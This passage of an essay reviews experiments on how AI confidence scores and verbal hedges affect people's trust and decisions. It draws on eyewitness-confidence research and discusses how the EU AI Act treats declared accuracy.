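Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict whether individuals in a 1994 census earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants saw facts such as age, occupation and marital status, made a prediction, and then chose between it and an AI model's. Some also saw the model's confidence, expressed as how often it was right about similar people, such as "correct 8 times out of 10".

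Participants who saw the model's confidence used its prediction more often when that confidence was above 80%, while the others relied on the model about equally at every level. The display therefore did what Dorsch and Deroy hope a second score will do, but it did not make the final predictions more accurate. Working alone, participants were right 65% of the time and the model 75%. They did worse than the model even on the cases where it was least sure, and they already mostly agreed with it where it was very sure. The experiment had only nine people in each combination of conditions, so it could have missed a small improvement.

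In Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, 1,224 people predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event would want to see their date again. All of them saw the same predictions from a model, but some saw confidence figures between 50% and 80% and others saw figures between 80% and 100%. When the model was right only 55% of the time, people shown the higher figures thought it was about 7 percentage points more accurate than the others did. The higher figures had no reliable effect on how often people followed the model. The experiment shows that inflated confidence can make a poor model seem better, but it doesn't test whether people can use confidence to pick out doubtful predictions, because each person saw only high or only low figures.

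### What models know and what people think they know

Chat models usually give an explanation but no confidence score. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge an answer from its explanation. The 301 participants read answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, and estimated the chance that each was right. The researchers compared these estimates with the models' internal confidence, calculated from the probabilities the models gave to possible answers.

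The models' internal confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.75 to 0.78. Participants who relied on the models' ordinary explanations did not do much better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.59 to 0.60. The explanations therefore left out useful information that the models contained about their own errors. Longer explanations made people more confident in an answer but no better at judging whether it was right.

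Steyvers and colleagues also had the models write explanations that began "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence rose and fell with the wording, so they understood it. To estimate the effect of matching the wording to the models' internal confidence, the researchers kept only the cases in which the two happened to match. In those cases, people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and their estimates were closer to how often the models were right.

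No participant used a model that consistently hedged when its internal confidence was low. Someone who did might learn over time to rely on the wording more, or might stop noticing it.

Steyvers and colleagues found no improvement in people's own answers, even when the wording matched the model's confidence. On the multiple-choice questions, participants gave the same answer as the model 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39%. Participants could learn from the hedges that an answer was doubtful, but not which answer was better.

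### When people can look things up

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) reports a newer trial in which 192 people answered eight difficult medical questions. Each question came with an answer from GPT-4o-mini, and half of the answers were wrong. Participants could check the answer before deciding, by following its links or searching Google. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. The others saw a single score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or shading on individual words the model had been less likely to choose.

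| Display | Agreed with the AI | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67% | 66% |
| Whole answer | 66% | 62% |
| Each step | 67% | 65% |
| Individual words | 73% | 65% |

Shading individual words made people agree with the AI more often, which is not what a warning should do. Showing scores for each step made people check less. They followed links on 32% of questions, compared with 56% without a display, and searched the web on 25%, compared with 34%. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that these participants may have judged the answer from the scores instead of looking elsewhere. If so, the display replaced some of the checking it should have prompted. None of the differences in accuracy was statistically significant, but with 48 people in each group, the study could have missed a small loss.

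All four groups did much better than the 50% they would have scored by accepting every answer, so they knew or found out something the model had got wrong. Participants' lack of knowledge therefore can't fully explain why the displays failed. The displays may have failed because the scores they showed were poor. The researchers chose the scores to reproduce what current methods provide, not for their quality, and they note that such scores are often too high even when an answer is wrong. The trial is therefore better evidence about displaying untested scores than about displaying good ones.

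In *Trustworthiness Perceptions of Machine Learning Algorithms*, 130 people monitored a model that sorted images. They did better when the model's confidence was closer to its accuracy than when it was highly confident whether or not it was right. The more accurate confidence may have helped because people can often judge an image for themselves.

A model's confidence can also affect how sure people are of their own decisions. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' confidence in their decisions was about 0.2 to 0.4 points higher on a seven-point scale when the AI's certainty was high. Explaining the uncertainty did not change their confidence. They were almost as confident after wrong advice as after right advice, so their confidence was little help in spotting wrong advice.

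Most of these experiments found that confidence displays changed what people believed or how much they relied on the AI, without improving their final decisions. Decisions seem to improve only when the signal distinguishes right answers from wrong ones and the user has a better way to handle the doubtful ones. A hospital that adds confidence figures to a system should therefore also decide what its doctors will do when the figure is low, such as order a second test.

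### When a witness's confidence is worth having

Courts also have to decide how far to trust an eyewitness's stated confidence. In 2017 John Wixted and Gary Wells reviewed the research in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy*. They concluded that when police use good procedures to test a witness's memory, confidence and accuracy are strongly related, and adults who identify a suspect with high confidence are usually right. With an unfair line-up, even a very confident identification can be unreliable. Many psychologists had previously thought that confidence was a poor guide to whether a witness had identified the right person.

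A good line-up contains only one suspect, who doesn't stand out from the others. The officer in charge warns the witness that the culprit may not be there. The officer doesn't know which person is the suspect, and so can't hint at who it is. The witness says how confident she is as soon as she makes her first identification. By the time of a trial, a hesitant witness may have become certain because other people have told her she was right.

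Each of these conditions has a rough equivalent for AI. A user who asks "The limit is four grams a day, isn't it?" has made one answer stand out. A tester can warn the model that all the listed options may be wrong, and avoid revealing which answer she expects. She can also record the confidence the model states with its first answer, before anyone praises or disputes that answer.

Evidence suggests that such conditions matter for models too. In *Anthropomimetic Uncertainty*, Ulmer, Lorson and colleagues (2025) cite work in which a user's uncertainty influenced the model's. They also asked six commercial models the same 250 trivia questions in different imagined situations, such as an employee trying to impress a boss or a suspect facing an interrogator. How well the models' confidence matched their accuracy varied drastically between situations. A match measured on neutral test questions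 may therefore not hold for a user who starts by talking about her boss.

Good conditions are not enough by themselves, since Model C would state 99% confidence in everything however carefully someone questioned it. Findings about witnesses also generalise more easily than findings about models, because one adult's memory works much like another's, while a record for one model may not hold for the next.

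### Whether users want to hear doubt

A company might object that its customers prefer decisive answers and will switch from a model that hedges to one that doesn't. Training data provide some support for this. Developers often use reward models, which learn from people's choices between replies and then score a chat model's output during training. According to Ulmer and colleagues, researchers found that reward models scored plain statements above emphatic ones and gave hedged statements negative scores. The people who made those choices had apparently preferred replies without hedges.

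But people may feel differently once they discover an error. Ulmer and colleagues cite two 2007 experiments on witness credibility by Elizabeth Tenney and colleagues. An error damaged a witness's credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. After an error, a less confident witness could even seem more credible than a more confident one. People appear to care whether a speaker's confidence is a good guide to her accuracy, as well as how confident she sounds.

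This reply works only if users find the errors. A lawyer in court has every reason to look for them, but suppose Model C's user checks only one answer in 20, at random. After 200 answers, C has made about 20 errors and she has probably found one. A confident model can keep its good reputation with a user like her for a long time, so a company can't count on the market to punish false certainty.

Contrary to another of the objection's assumptions, an honest model would not have to hedge constantly. Model B gives 95% confidence to 60 of its 100 answers and could state those plainly. Users may dislike hedges partly because so many are routine and tell them nothing. What people prefer when they compare two replies may also differ from what they would want if they knew the correct answer. A developer could test this by telling raters the correct answer before they score the replies. A rater who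 knows that a dose is wrong is unlikely to reward a reply that stated it without a warning.

### Expressing doubt as people do

Ulmer and colleagues propose "anthropomimetic" (human-imitating) uncertainty, in which models follow the norms people use to communicate uncertainty. A model should use similar words for similar levels of confidence in every conversation, adapt them to the listener, and explain why it is unsure. They think people will treat conversational systems as somewhat human regardless, so models should express doubt in ways people can interpret. They say they do not want models to seem more human.

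Consistency is the best part of the proposal, because without it a user can't learn what a particular model's "fairly sure" means. Other human norms are less suitable. People often hedge out of politeness, as when telling a manager "you might have misunderstood". If a model copied this habit, its hedges would be a worse guide to errors because they would partly reflect the listener's status. And if a model adapted its hedges to each listener, a record of what "probably" meant to one user might not apply to another.

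Words are also imprecise. In studies that Ulmer and colleagues cite, people used or understood "possible" to mean anything from 17% to 89%. Listeners took it to mean a higher chance when the outcome was deafness than when it was insomnia. People tend to prefer expressing uncertainty in words but hearing it in numbers, although this varies with the subject. A model could give both, such as "probably, about 70%", but the number would be useful only if someone had tested it.

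Norms also differ between languages. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, recruited 45 bilingual speakers for each of French, German and Japanese. Participants saw a hard geography question and only the start of a model's reply, such as "I think it's…", and decided whether to rely on the model or look up the answer. They saw half the questions in English and half in the other language.

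On average, participants relied on strongly worded replies about 65% of the time. In a separate test on exam questions, about 15% of GPT-4o's strongly worded answers were wrong. Whether relying on such answers is a mistake depends on the stakes. Under Chow's rule, it makes sense to accept answers that are right 85% of the time if an error is no more than about six times as bad as having to check an answer. That is probably true of geography trivia but not of drug doses.

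GPT-4o hedged more often in Japanese than in English, but the same people were more willing to rely on a hedged reply in Japanese, apparently because hedging is so common in Japanese that it means less. Rathi and colleagues multiplied how often people relied on confidently worded replies by how often those replies were wrong, and got 12% for GPT-4o in Japanese and 7% in English. A developer who tested hedges only on English speakers would have underestimated the risk in Japanese.

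Human-sounding hedges can also make users trust a model too much, if users assume that it, like a pharmacist, has a reputation to lose. But Villavicencio and colleagues cite an experiment by Sunnie Kim and colleagues in which "I'm not sure, but…" reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal phrase about uncertainty did, so the most human-sounding hedge may also be the best warning. Answers without hedges are the greater danger, because a user who has seen a model express doubt may assume that it has no doubts about an answer it doesn't hedge.

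### Who should vouch for the signal

A user can't test a model's confidence on 300 questions before asking about a painkiller, so she depends on someone who has. Jones accepts that certification boards can support a person's assessment of herself, and a model could get the same help. According to Alfano and Huijts, someone who vouches for another person makes himself accountable if that person proves untrustworthy. They give two reasons for accepting his word. People who are competent in a field tend to be good at judging others in it, and someone who cares about you is unlikely to recommend a person he expects to let you down.

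The second reason is weak when a company vouches for its own product, because it gains from the sale. The first reason also needs care, because a doctor may be a good judge of whether a model's answers are right but can't judge its confidence without scoring many answers. A certifier would need an answer key the developer has never seen.

The European Union's AI Act makes the provider, the company that places a system on the market, responsible for stating how accurate a high-risk system is. As adopted in 2024, Article 15 requires high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to be appropriately accurate. The provider must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics it used in the instructions for use. Under Article 13, the instructions must also state the accuracy users can expect and any known or foreseeable circumstances that could affect it. For most kinds of standalone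 high-risk system, the provider checks its own compliance without an outside assessor.

These duties do not apply yet. The law is partly in force and will take full effect in 2028, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) attributes the delay to an amending regulation that the EU published in July 2026. The new dates for high-risk systems are 2 December 2027 for standalone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems built into products, according to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*.

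Neither article, as adopted, mentions the quality of a system's confidence. The providers of Models A and B could both declare an accuracy of 75%, and Model C's provider could declare 90%, making it look like the best of the three. Article 13 does require providers, where applicable, to supply information that helps the organisation using a system interpret its output. If the output includes "95%", a regulator could reasonably read Article 13 as requiring the provider to explain how often such answers are right. But this requirement is not explicit, and a provider could argue that a general description is enough.

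Technical standards could settle the matter. Danish Standards says the delay was partly meant to have standards ready before the duties begin, so that companies can turn the legal requirements into working procedures. A standard could require providers to report, for each level of confidence, how many answers they tested, what share were right, what kinds of question they used and which version of the system they tested. A hospital could then compare how often B and C are right at each level of confidence, which is what matters to its doctors.

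Someone independent would still need to check these declarations, because people believe them. Rechkemmer and Yin told some participants that a model had been 90% accurate in earlier tests and told others 60%. Both groups saw the same predictions, only 55% of which were right. Participants who had heard "90%" rated the model as more accurate, and when they disagreed with it, they switched to its prediction 5.5 percentage points more often.
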